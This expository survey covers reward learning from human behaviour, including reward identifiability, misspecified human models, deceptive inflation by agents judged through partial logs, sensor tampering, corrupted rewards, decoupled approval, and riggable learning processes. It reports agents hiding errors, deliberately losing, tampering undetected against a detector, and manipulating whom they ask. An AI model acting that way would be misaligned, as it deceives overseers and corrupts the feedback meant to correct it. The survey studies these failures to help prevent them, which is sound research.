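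Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two options are. With β = 1, a person picks the better clip 73% of the time if it is worth 1 more and 95% of the time if it is worth 3 more. Someone who never makes mistakes picks it every time in both cases. Suppose a robot can carry one box for a reward of 1, or try to carry two, with a 50% chance of success and a reward of 0 for failure. If success is worth 3, the robot should try, because the average reward is 1.5. If success is worth only 1.5, the average is 0.75 and it shouldn't. Error-free comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases, so the robot can't learn from them whether to try.

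### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining candidate reward functions lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people supplied it. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they may not settle choices between gambles.

The ambiguity can matter a great deal if the environment changes. Suppose the robot moves to an office with flimsier cups and spills half of those it grabs. If holding a cup is worth +1 and spilling it is worth −4, grabbing a cup is now worth −1.5. Under the alternative, with 0 for holding and +5 for spilling, grabbing is worth +2.5, so the robot grabs every cup it can. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any source of evidence that leaves open how reward is divided between an action's possible results. For every state-action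 pair whose transition probabilities have changed, any expected reward is consistent with the old evidence. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, so this particular ambiguity disappears if the designer knows that rewards depend only on the state and action.

Evidence from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. If people's behaviour showed that grabbing was worth 0.5 in the old office and −1.5 in the new one, only +1 for holding and −4 for spilling would fit both. Combining different kinds of evidence also reduces ambiguity, but only if they leave different questions unresolved. Skalse and colleagues note that most kinds seem to leave similar questions unresolved within a single environment, so observing people in another office may be more useful than collecting another kind of evidence in the same one.

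Real demonstrations are also less informative than a full policy, because an expert never visits some states. If everyone avoids the storeroom, we can infer a limit on how good it is, since otherwise they would go in. We can infer much less about how bad it is or which actions are best inside it.

### Telling goals from mistakes

All these results assume that the learner knows how people turn their goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It models a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, π = p(R), and includes all the person's biases and errors. The learner knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, but sees neither p nor R.

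Suppose someone always walks round the carpet. Several explanations predict exactly this behaviour, including the natural one, that they want to keep the carpet clean.

| What the person wants | How they choose | What a robot serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| A clean carpet | Fairly sensibly | Keep off the carpet |
| Nothing | The same way whatever they want | Anything |
| To do exactly what they do at each moment | Perfectly | Copy them, mistakes included |
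| To avoid exactly what they do at each moment | As badly as possible | Anything they wouldn't do |
| A dirty carpet | The opposite of sensibly | Walk on the carpet |

The dirty-carpet explanation reverses both the reward function and the planner, which leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Any explanation can be reversed in this way. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits the behaviour. Whatever policy the robot follows, under some of these reward functions it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could.

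Preferring simple explanations does not rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. With a little extra code to apply the planner to the reward, any such program can also produce the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The explanation "wants nothing and behaves this way anyway" is the policy plus a little extra code, so it is about as short as an explanation can be, and so are the two that refer to exactly what the person does at each moment.

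The natural explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include details like these for every bias. Suppose the policy takes a million bits to describe, each strange explanation adds 100 bits and the natural one adds 10,000. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit then makes each strange explanation 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as probable as the natural one. The reversed twin is about as long as the natural explanation, because it adds only two minus signs.

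Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are short, given a reasonable programming language, but they can only argue that the natural one is longer. A sufficiently odd language could make the natural explanation the shortest, but designing such a language would require already knowing the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

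They also give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds them.

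### Assumptions that settle it

People do judge each other's goals, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a learner infer the rest.

Fairly weak assumptions about how people choose can rule out many reward functions. One is that someone with a simple choice and all the relevant facts usually picks what they prefer. If they usually pick a clean carpet over a dirty one, they don't prefer the dirty one, and they aren't indifferent. The Boltzmann formula is a much stronger assumption of the same kind. The argument shows that designers can't leave the learner to discover the whole human model, but it doesn't show that learning rewards is hopeless.

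Combining kinds of evidence helps if each comes with such an assumption. Suppose someone often crosses the carpet when late but has put up a sign asking people to keep off it. The crossings alone suggest that the person doesn't care about the carpet. A learner that assumes signs are usually sincere and hurried people are careless can conclude that the person does care. Without these assumptions the sign adds nothing, because putting up a sign is also behaviour, and the strange explanations can account for it too.

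Evidence about how a person decides could also help. If Alice were a computer program, her designers could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. Checking this in a brain would be even harder.

In a discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Jessica Taylor noted that even a prior containing the right explanation may not be enough. People might like apples, or they might dislike apples but act as if they liked them, and no amount of data would show which is true. Paul Christiano replied to Armstrong that the usual approach is to specify how people's fixed but hidden preferences affect what they do and say, and then apply Bayes' rule. He agreed that such a model is very hard to specify.

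### How human models go wrong

A learner can be wrong about which of a person's movements are choices. If someone knocks a phone into the bin with an elbow, a robot that records this as a choice will conclude that phones belong in bins. Video makes the problem worse because it shows movements but does not show which ones were deliberate.

What people do also depends on what they know. Someone who throws away an envelope may not know there is a cheque in it. A robot that assumes they knew will underestimate how much they want the cheque.

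Long plans cause a different problem, because the wrong goal can predict a person's behaviour better than the real one. Suppose someone practises Italian verbs for 99 evenings and on the hundredth uses them to order dinner in Rome. A model in which the person simply enjoys practising verbs predicts 99 of the 100 evenings correctly. A model with the real goal but a slight error about how practice serves it might get more than one evening wrong. Choosing the model that predicts better would then select the wrong goal.

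A robot that watches someone procrastinate can quickly become confident that they don't care about the task. Suppose someone has nine days to write a report. If they care about it, writing is worth 1 more than waiting each day, and if they don't, waiting is worth 1 more. They wait for eight days and write it on the ninth. With β = 1, each day of waiting divides the odds that they care by e, or about 2.7, and the day of writing multiplies them by e. A robot that started with even odds ends up 99.9% sure that they don't care, even though they finished the report.

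Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much this kind of error matters in small simulated tasks, including a driving task. They simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once assuming that everyone was Boltzmann-rational. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead sees a nearby reward but not a distant one, and goes to the nearby one. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. With the correct model, some biases made rewards easier to infer than they would be from a less biased person.

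The Boltzmann model can tolerate some errors. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that the model leads to the optimal policies in the long run only if people take the best actions most often. A person who sometimes takes a short cut across the carpet can meet this condition, but the procrastinator does not, because he makes the wrong choice on eight days out of nine.

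### How large the errors can be

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that it may not be when actions vary continuously. For any set of demonstrations and any human model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model in every state, but for whom the learner infers a reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

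In a version of their example, a person sets a dial between 0 and 1, and a robot tries to infer whether they prefer low or high settings. They choose 0.9, so the robot concludes that they prefer high ones. In fact they prefer low settings but have an odd tendency to stop in a range around 0.9 that is only a trillionth of the dial wide. They are a billion times more likely to stop there than the robot's model predicts, but that is still only about one time in a thousand. So although the model is almost right about their behaviour in general, it leads the robot to infer the opposite of their real preference when they choose 0.9.

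Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to fall exactly on the actions in the data. They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared reward error ≤ (2 / c) × average difference in behaviour

The difference in behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the person's actions with the model's in the states the person visits. The constant c describes how sharply the probability of an action falls as the reward moves away from the values that best explain that action. If c is 0.5 and the difference is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most 0.2. Halving the difference halves the limit on the average squared error.

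The result requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be a concave function of the reward. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. For instance, somebody who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition, even though it sounds natural.

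Their experiments used small grids and Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how their controls worked or were still learning the game. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. In every case, the inferred reward became more accurate as the model of the person became more accurate.

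These tests were fairly easy because the robot had to infer only one number each time, such as the position of the landing pad. In the test with real players, the researchers created better models by mixing in more of a policy that copied those players. This shows that a better model would help, but not that anyone could build one for a task where the goal is unknown. Hong and colleagues also assume that the correct model would identify a unique reward, so their guarantee doesn't resolve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

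### People who are still learning

Someone who has just joined a film service may try documentaries, comedies and thrillers before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer from such a person's choices alone, when only the person sees the rewards.

Suppose first that we know only that the person's average loss from choosing the wrong films shrinks towards zero. The observer can then recommend films well simply by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. The observer's total loss is at most about the same as the person's. But no method can guarantee to recover the actual rewards. Once the person has settled on thrillers, the observer can't tell from their choices whether they like comedies almost as much or can't stand them.

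The observer can learn more if the person's choices become Boltzmann-rational as their own estimates improve. If they end up choosing thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with β = 1 a thriller is worth log(60/30) = 0.69 more than a comedy, and a comedy 1.10 more than a documentary. Early mistakes matter less as the data build up. The paper proves that averaging the person's choices in this way works if the observer knows β and the sum of all the rewards, which fixes the zero point.

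### Learning the link from behaviour to reward

Instead of assuming how people behave, a learner can study examples in which it knows what they were trying to do. Supervised Reward Inference, the method that Schwarzer and colleagues propose, needs many tasks for which it has both recordings of behaviour and the rewards of some states. It works as follows:

1. A neural network condenses several recordings of a person's behaviour into a short numerical summary of the task.
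2. A second network takes this summary and a state, and predicts the state's reward.
3. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and true rewards.
4. For a new task, the networks receive only the behaviour and supply rewards for an agent to learn from.

The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt at the task. Someone could point at the shelf where phones go, and the networks could learn what pointing means. With enough data, the method makes the best predictions that the behaviour allows, whatever people's biases are. In tests, it scored close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark with biased behaviour. It also learned to control a simulated robot arm from very poor demonstrations, about as well as the information in them allowed.

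This guarantee holds only if people behave the same way in training and in use, and if somebody knows the true rewards of the training tasks. Experimenters can know these rewards if they assign the goals, for instance by asking people to put a phone on a shelf. But people may pursue an assigned goal differently from one of their own, and nobody can look up the true reward for how someone wants to live. The method doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the labelled rewards supply information that behaviour alone doesn't.

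### Judges who see only part of what happened

A person who judges an AI system's work often sees only some of it, such as a summary or a log file. The standard method of learning from comparisons assumes that the person saw everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent learns when the person saw only part of the work.

In the main example, an agent installs a driver for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for calculations. Success is worth another 10 and failure −5. The agent can also use a command that hides error messages, but hiding a failure subtracts another 1. The judge sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 50% chance that it never tried.

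A hidden failure leaves the agent with a true total of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Stopping after the driver leaves it with 1. The judge can't tell these apart and scores both at the average, −2. An open failure scores 1 − 5 = −4, so hiding the failure raises its judged score from −4 to −2. If the installation succeeds half the time, the averages are:

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value | Judged value |
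|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

An agent trained on these judgements learns to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent makes the judge overestimate its performance. Hiding errors would benefit the agent unless the judge was more than 83% sure that a log with no error message meant a hidden failure.

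A suspicious judge can cause problems too. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver. If the judge is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping scores −4.4 while trying openly scores −2.5, so the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if a given state always looks the same to the judge, and training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, the agent must be doing at least one of the two.

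A perfectly rational judge who knew the agent's policy would not have this problem. If the agent always tries CUDA and hides its errors, that judge would know that every silent log means a hidden failure. The judge in the example keeps the 50% estimate because they don't know what the agent has learned.

The learner can try to correct for this by modelling what the judge believes. In four simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy. A version that knew the judge's exact beliefs found it in three, one of them by luck, but still hid errors in the worked case above. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. If the judge considers both equally likely, a reward of 10 for each produces the same judgements as a reward of 0 for success without the command and 20 for success with it. A learner that infers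 0 and 20 will use the command. Showing the judge a few complete records would take more resources but could reveal the difference.

In practice, nobody knows exactly what a judge believes, and people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs by a few features that people care about. In an early experiment, judges watching a video thought that a robot hand was holding a ball when it was only in front of it, and they gave it good scores. If the learner knows that they thought the hand was holding the ball, it can credit the praise to holding the ball and not to hovering in front of it. The judge's score is then

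Σ (how much of each feature the judge thinks is present) × (the feature's value)

If the judges' beliefs vary enough, the learner can solve for the values and apply them to the features that are really present. If judges always think that nothing valuable was thrown away when a room is tidy, their scores show only the combined value of tidiness and of keeping the valuables.

Lang and Forré also show that the learner's list of features doesn't have to match the judge's, as long as it can represent the judge's beliefs and values. They propose using the internal features of large AI models for this. The proposal is still theoretical, and someone would have to check that the model represents what people believe about a scene, not just what is in it.

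### People may not have one reward function

All these methods assume that there is a reward function to find, but people may not have one. Part of this objection is easy to answer. Someone might value a night's cleaning as a whole, and that value might not be a sum of rewards for separate steps. Lang and Forré allow for this by learning the value of a whole sequence directly.

Preferences may also be incomplete, meaning that a person prefers neither of two options but doesn't consider them equally good either. Suppose someone can't compare a kind letter with a clear one, so they pick between them at random. If a typo in the kind letter is then corrected, they always prefer the corrected version to the original, but they still can't compare it with the clear letter and pick at random again. No reward function fits these choices, because the random picks would make both versions of the kind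 letter exactly as good as the clear one, and therefore as good as each other.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that people forced to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a learner. This matters for the off switch because a robot that models people as unreliable has less reason to defer to them. The paper concludes that learners should allow for incomplete preferences. In practice, a person could answer "I can't compare these", and the robot could keep several reward functions for that person and treat one option as better only if it ranks higher under all of them. When the rankings differ, the robot could leave the choice to the person.

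Unsettled values are harder to deal with. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which question order changed people's reports of their values, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. In the discussion under Stuart Armstrong's post, Wei Dai said that some form of assistance game might be enough if people had well-defined values and were irrational in predictable ways, and if some other technical problems were solved. He doubted that people are like that, and worried that most don't know what their values are or how to find out.

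One reply in the same discussion was that these methods only need to learn short-term, practical preferences. A cleaning robot has to learn whether its owner needs the grey cables, not the owner's views on ethics. Christiano described another reply, which he understood to be Stuart Russell's view. On this view, people have preferences about how to think through moral questions, so an agent could learn to help them do that in ways they endorse, without learning all the answers. Both replies reduce what the agent has to learn. Learning only practical preferences seems reasonable for cleaning an office, but less so for a system whose decisions affect what people will want later.

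Finally, Hong and colleagues point out that learning a reward doesn't settle whose reward to learn. Suppose 70% of the staff want the robot to clear their desks and 30% hate it. A learner that treats their answers as one person's will infer, with β = 1, that clearing a desk is worth log(70/30) = 0.85 more than leaving it alone. It would infer the same from one person with a mild preference for a clear desk, and would then clear everyone's. Recording who gave each answer avoids this mistake when each person has their own desk, but somebody still has to decide how much each person's wishes count for the carpet they all share.

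## When the agent can influence the evidence about its objective

A robot can also influence the evidence about its reward by choosing whom to ask, avoiding asking, or altering its own reward sensor. A false signal doesn't make the floor cleaner, so a robot that pursues the latent reward seems to have no reason to do any of this, but that depends on what it believes about its signals.

### A chess player that loses on purpose

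Everitt and Hutter examine the question with a chess-playing agent that can tamper with its sensor. Their model, value reinforcement learning, has four parts:

- The true utility function, u*, gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent doesn't know it.
- The inner reward, u*(s), is what an honest judge awards in state s.
- The delusion function, d_s, describes what the sensor does to that award. A working sensor leaves it alone, and a rigged one might turn every award into 1.
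- The observed reward, r = d_s(u*(s)), is the only one of these numbers the agent sees.

The agent starts with a prior C(u) over utility functions and values an action a at

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) C(u | s, r) u(s)

B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, B(r | s) is the probability of observing r in s, and C(u | s, r) is the posterior. The sum runs over s, r and u.

This is the value learner from earlier that assumes every reward signal is correct. When it observes reward r in state s, it rules out every utility function that doesn't assign exactly r to s, so V(a) equals the expected observed reward, as it does for an ordinary reward maximiser.

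Suppose the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and can set its sensor to any value. It considers two utility functions, which both give 0 to the neutral position. The true one, with a prior of 2/3, gives −1 for losing, and the other gives +1. If the agent loses and fixes its sensor at 1, only the second function fits the reading, so the agent values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. It therefore loses on purpose and concludes that losing was the goal.

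The mistake is in the likelihood. An agent that knew its sensor was stuck at 1 would learn nothing from seeing a 1. Its probabilities would stay at 2/3 and 1/3, losing would be worth −1/3, and it would choose the neutral position. But Everitt and Hutter fear that a correct model of tampering would be too hard to write in most cases. If the agent represents the world in a neural network, its designers may not be able to tell which states involve a broken sensor.

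### Making two beliefs agree

Their solution restricts the agent's actions without requiring a list of ways to tamper. The agent already assigns two probabilities to each possible reward r in a state s. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe r. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s, which the agent calculates by adding the prior probabilities of the utility functions that assign r to s. The agent may take an action only if B and C are equal for every reward in every state the action could lead to.

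If the agent loses with a working sensor, both predictions are −1 with probability 2/3 and +1 with probability 1/3, so the rule allows this action. If it loses with the sensor stuck at +1, it is certain to observe +1 but assigns only probability 1/3 to the true utility being +1, so the rule forbids this action.

For any permitted action, the average posterior equals the prior:

Σ B(r | s) C(u | s, r) = Σ C(r | s) × C(u) C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = C(u)

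The first step uses the rule to replace B with C and then applies Bayes' rule. The two C(r | s) terms cancel, and the remaining probabilities of r add up to 1. The value of an action is now

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

The observed reward drops out, leaving the expected utility of the state. Losing has an expected utility of −1/3 and the neutral position 0, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards it sees, just as opening a fridge can show whether there is milk inside. But the decision to open the fridge is not evidence about whether there is milk.

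The proof assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor works and that at least one action passes the test. It also assumes that no candidate utility function assigns value to the sensor reading itself, because such a function would fit any reading and directly give tampering a high utility. The result covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences as an open problem.

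Some tampering passes the test. A sensor stuck at 0 passes in the neutral position, since both utility functions predict 0 there. If the two functions were equally likely, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would also pass after a loss, and the agent would learn the wrong function. But the agent has no reason to swap the signals, and Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors rarely fail unless the agent has a reason to break them.

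The method was tested on a toy problem with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four sensor settings. The ordinary agent always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum reward. The constrained agent worked out its prior over ten utility functions from just two states where the sensor was known to work. In most versions of the problem, only states with working sensors passed its test.

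### When any reward might be false

Rewards can also be wrong without deliberate tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. They model such problems as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process, which is an ordinary Markov decision process plus a corruption function that turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. The model covers software bugs, deceived supervisors and hijacked sensors.

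Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can't rule out any reward function or any corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

We can prove this by pairing any world with a mirror world, where each true reward r becomes 1 − r, and adjusting the corruption function so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. Suppose the best and worst possible totals over 100 steps in the first world are 80 and 20. The best total in the mirror world is then 100 − 20, which is also 80. An agent that earns 60 in the first world earns 40 in the mirror world, so its regrets are 20 and 40. The two regrets always add up to 60, the gap between the best and worst totals, so at least one of them is 30 or more. The argument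 resembles the earlier one about the person who secretly wants a dirty carpet, where reversing both the goal and the planner left the behaviour unchanged.

Some limit on the corruption is therefore necessary. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always sees true rewards in certain "safe" states, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. They also make the task easy by letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and by giving many states high rewards.

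Even then, treating the reward as evidence can fail badly. Once the agent has seen everything, it settles in whichever state looks best given its prior. If that state is corrupt, no further observation will reveal it. With ten risky states, two of which may be corrupt, the regret can reach 0.9 per step. This is a worst case, and no agent can do better on average if the prior is right. But the agent then has to rely entirely on its prior to judge which rewards are false, because the data can't show this.

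The experiments used a small grid with one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The table gives the average true reward per step after a million steps.

| Good tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Random choice of high-reward tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, where it observed a reward of about 0.92 per step. The softmax agent chose better-looking actions more often but not always. The last agent, a quantiliser, picked a random tile from those whose observed reward was above a threshold, here 0.2, and stayed on it. Its results varied a lot between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile. With one good tile, higher thresholds gave only 0.05 to 0.13.

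### Feedback about somewhere else

Randomness reduces the damage but doesn't help the agent identify which rewards are false. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state is "self-observing", meaning that the agent observes a state's reward only while in that state. If the reward it observes in the shower is too high, nothing it observes in other states can contradict it.

Decoupled feedback lets the agent learn the reward of a state other than the one it is in. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower. Each observation involves two states, the one the agent is in and the one it learns about, and the corruption depends on the first.

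Suppose there are two states, A and B, whose rewards are 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be (0, 1), but they could also be (0, 0) if B is corrupt or (1, 1) if A is. With decoupled feedback, the agent sees rewards for both A and B in each state. If it sees (0, 1) in both states, the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both states to be corrupt.

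The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. In the second case it takes a majority vote, which works because at most q of the reports can be false. If the agent then maximises expected true reward, its average regret shrinks to zero. The proof establishes only that learning takes finite time. With ten states, four actions and up to five steps between states, the proof's upper bound on that time is about 21 billion steps, though a sensible explorer would need far fewer.

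Everitt and colleagues compare four sources of evidence on this basis:

| Source | What the agent can learn about from where it stands | Can it detect false reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Only its current state | No |
| Assistance games | States the person could soon reach | Sometimes |
| Stories about human life | Any state a story can describe | Yes, if it hears stories in enough places |
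| Semi-supervised labels | Any state a supervisor evaluates | Yes, if it gets the evaluation in a safe place |

The assistance game is a borderline case. Suppose a fault in one room makes the robot think its owner always chooses to stay there, yet they end up leaving half the time. The owner may want to leave and succeed half the time, or want to stay and fail half the time, and both explanations predict everything the robot sees. If the robot considers faults unlikely, it will stay in the room for good. An example like this is harder to construct than the shower example, so agents in assistance games may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

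The favourable conclusion about semi-supervised labels applies only when the supervisor can judge the shower while the robot is somewhere else, such as back in the lab. If the robot just sees its usual reward on a random tenth of its steps, each label still comes from the state it describes, so feedback from other states can't be used to check the shower's reward. Cross-checking also can't correct a supervisor who makes the same mistake everywhere. The grid experiments didn't test this kind of decoupled feedback.

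### Asking about an action it might not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) did test a form of it, using neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor how good the second would be. Only that answer changes the policy.

Suppose a robot can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the rating the robot receives. An ordinary agent sees 1 for working and 10 for pressing, so it learns to press. An agent with decoupled feedback chooses which action to ask about independently of which action it takes. If it presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 on average to the ratings it receives for both actions. Working averages 6 and pressing averages 5, so the agent learns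 to work.

In mathematical terms, the average update for a policy π with adjustable parameters θ is

E[ (approval of k + corruption) × ∇ log π(k | s) ]

where k is the action the agent asks about and ∇ shows how to change θ to make k more likely. The average of ∇ log π(k | s) is always zero, and the corruption is independent of k, so the corruption term averages to zero.

In the experiment, the agent collected apples in a three-dimensional simulation. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, and the agent could push the blocks.

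| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, not read from the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The detector caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

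Most of the improvement came from approval rather than decoupling. Both approval agents took the action with the highest approval at each step, so they had no incentive to work towards later chances to tamper. Without decoupling, the agent still tampered when it came across a block on its way to the apples. The pattern was similar with a second learning algorithm, where the agent tampered in 26% of episodes without decoupling and 12% with it.

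The approval came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards, so it already accounted for long-term consequences. A human supervisor would have to judge those consequences. The guarantee also holds only if tampering changes all answers by the same amount. If the robot could make the supervisor approve specifically of button-pressing, decoupling wouldn't help. And the method doesn't discourage tampering, so some accidental tampering remains.

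### Choosing the answer by choosing whom to ask

An agent can also influence what it learns about its objective when no signal is false. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child asks the mother and thereby determines the career, even though either parent would answer sincerely.

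They define a learning process as a rule that takes a complete history h, meaning everything the agent did and saw, and gives a probability for each reward function, P(R | h). The agent then maximises

Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) R(h)

Its policy π affects the history, so it affects both how well the agent does and the standard for judging it. Two properties limit this:

- A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise it is riggable.
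- A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not change it.

If the parents always agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable, because either parent would give the same answer. If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but can still be influenced. Both careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents would give different answers, the child's goal depends on which one was asked.

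An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

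An agent with a riggable process may even accept a guaranteed loss. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both careers, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent behave this way, choosing a policy that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. An agent with an unriggable process never does this.

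In a test of the example on a small grid, each move gave a reward of −0.1, and the mother was further away than the father. The correct career was whatever the mother would say. Before asking, the ordinary agent gave each career a 50% probability. A second agent used the answer the mother would give as its standard, whether or not it asked her.

| What the agents know in advance | Ordinary agent | True reward | Second agent | True reward |
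|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asks the mother, then becomes a banker | 9.5 | Becomes a banker | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids asking and becomes a banker | −0.1 | Becomes a doctor | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| The parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent can predict the answer, but it treats the question as open until someone replies. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a similar problem called "Cake or Death". An agent can bake one cake or kill three people, and it gives each goal a 50% chance of being right. It knows the answer will be "cake" if it asks. Asking is worth 1, but staying uncertain and killing three people is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

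Armstrong's remedy is a rule called conservation of expected ethics, which Everitt and Hutter adapted for their proof. It requires that no action change the expected probability of any goal. An agent that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore already believe that answer.

Even this rule needs strengthening. Suppose an agent has two possible goals, each equally likely to be the right one. It can achieve the easier goal three times or the harder one once, and it will learn which is easier before it acts. If asked, a reliable person would say that the harder goal is the right one. Asking satisfies the rule, because the agent doesn't yet know which goal is harder and so the expected probability of each stays at 50%. But asking also lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, so the agent avoids it. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any fact, such as "cakes are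 easy", but says it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets this condition.

### What the remedies cost

The second agent in the grid experiment used a counterfactual remedy. The designers choose a fixed policy, in this case "go to the mother", and the agent pursues the reward function it would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own, but doing so achieves nothing if it must instead maximise the function that would have been there had nobody switched the agent on.

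This can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the agent has to predict what people would have said in a situation that never happened. The designers also have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers may have to give up some ability to correct the agent later.

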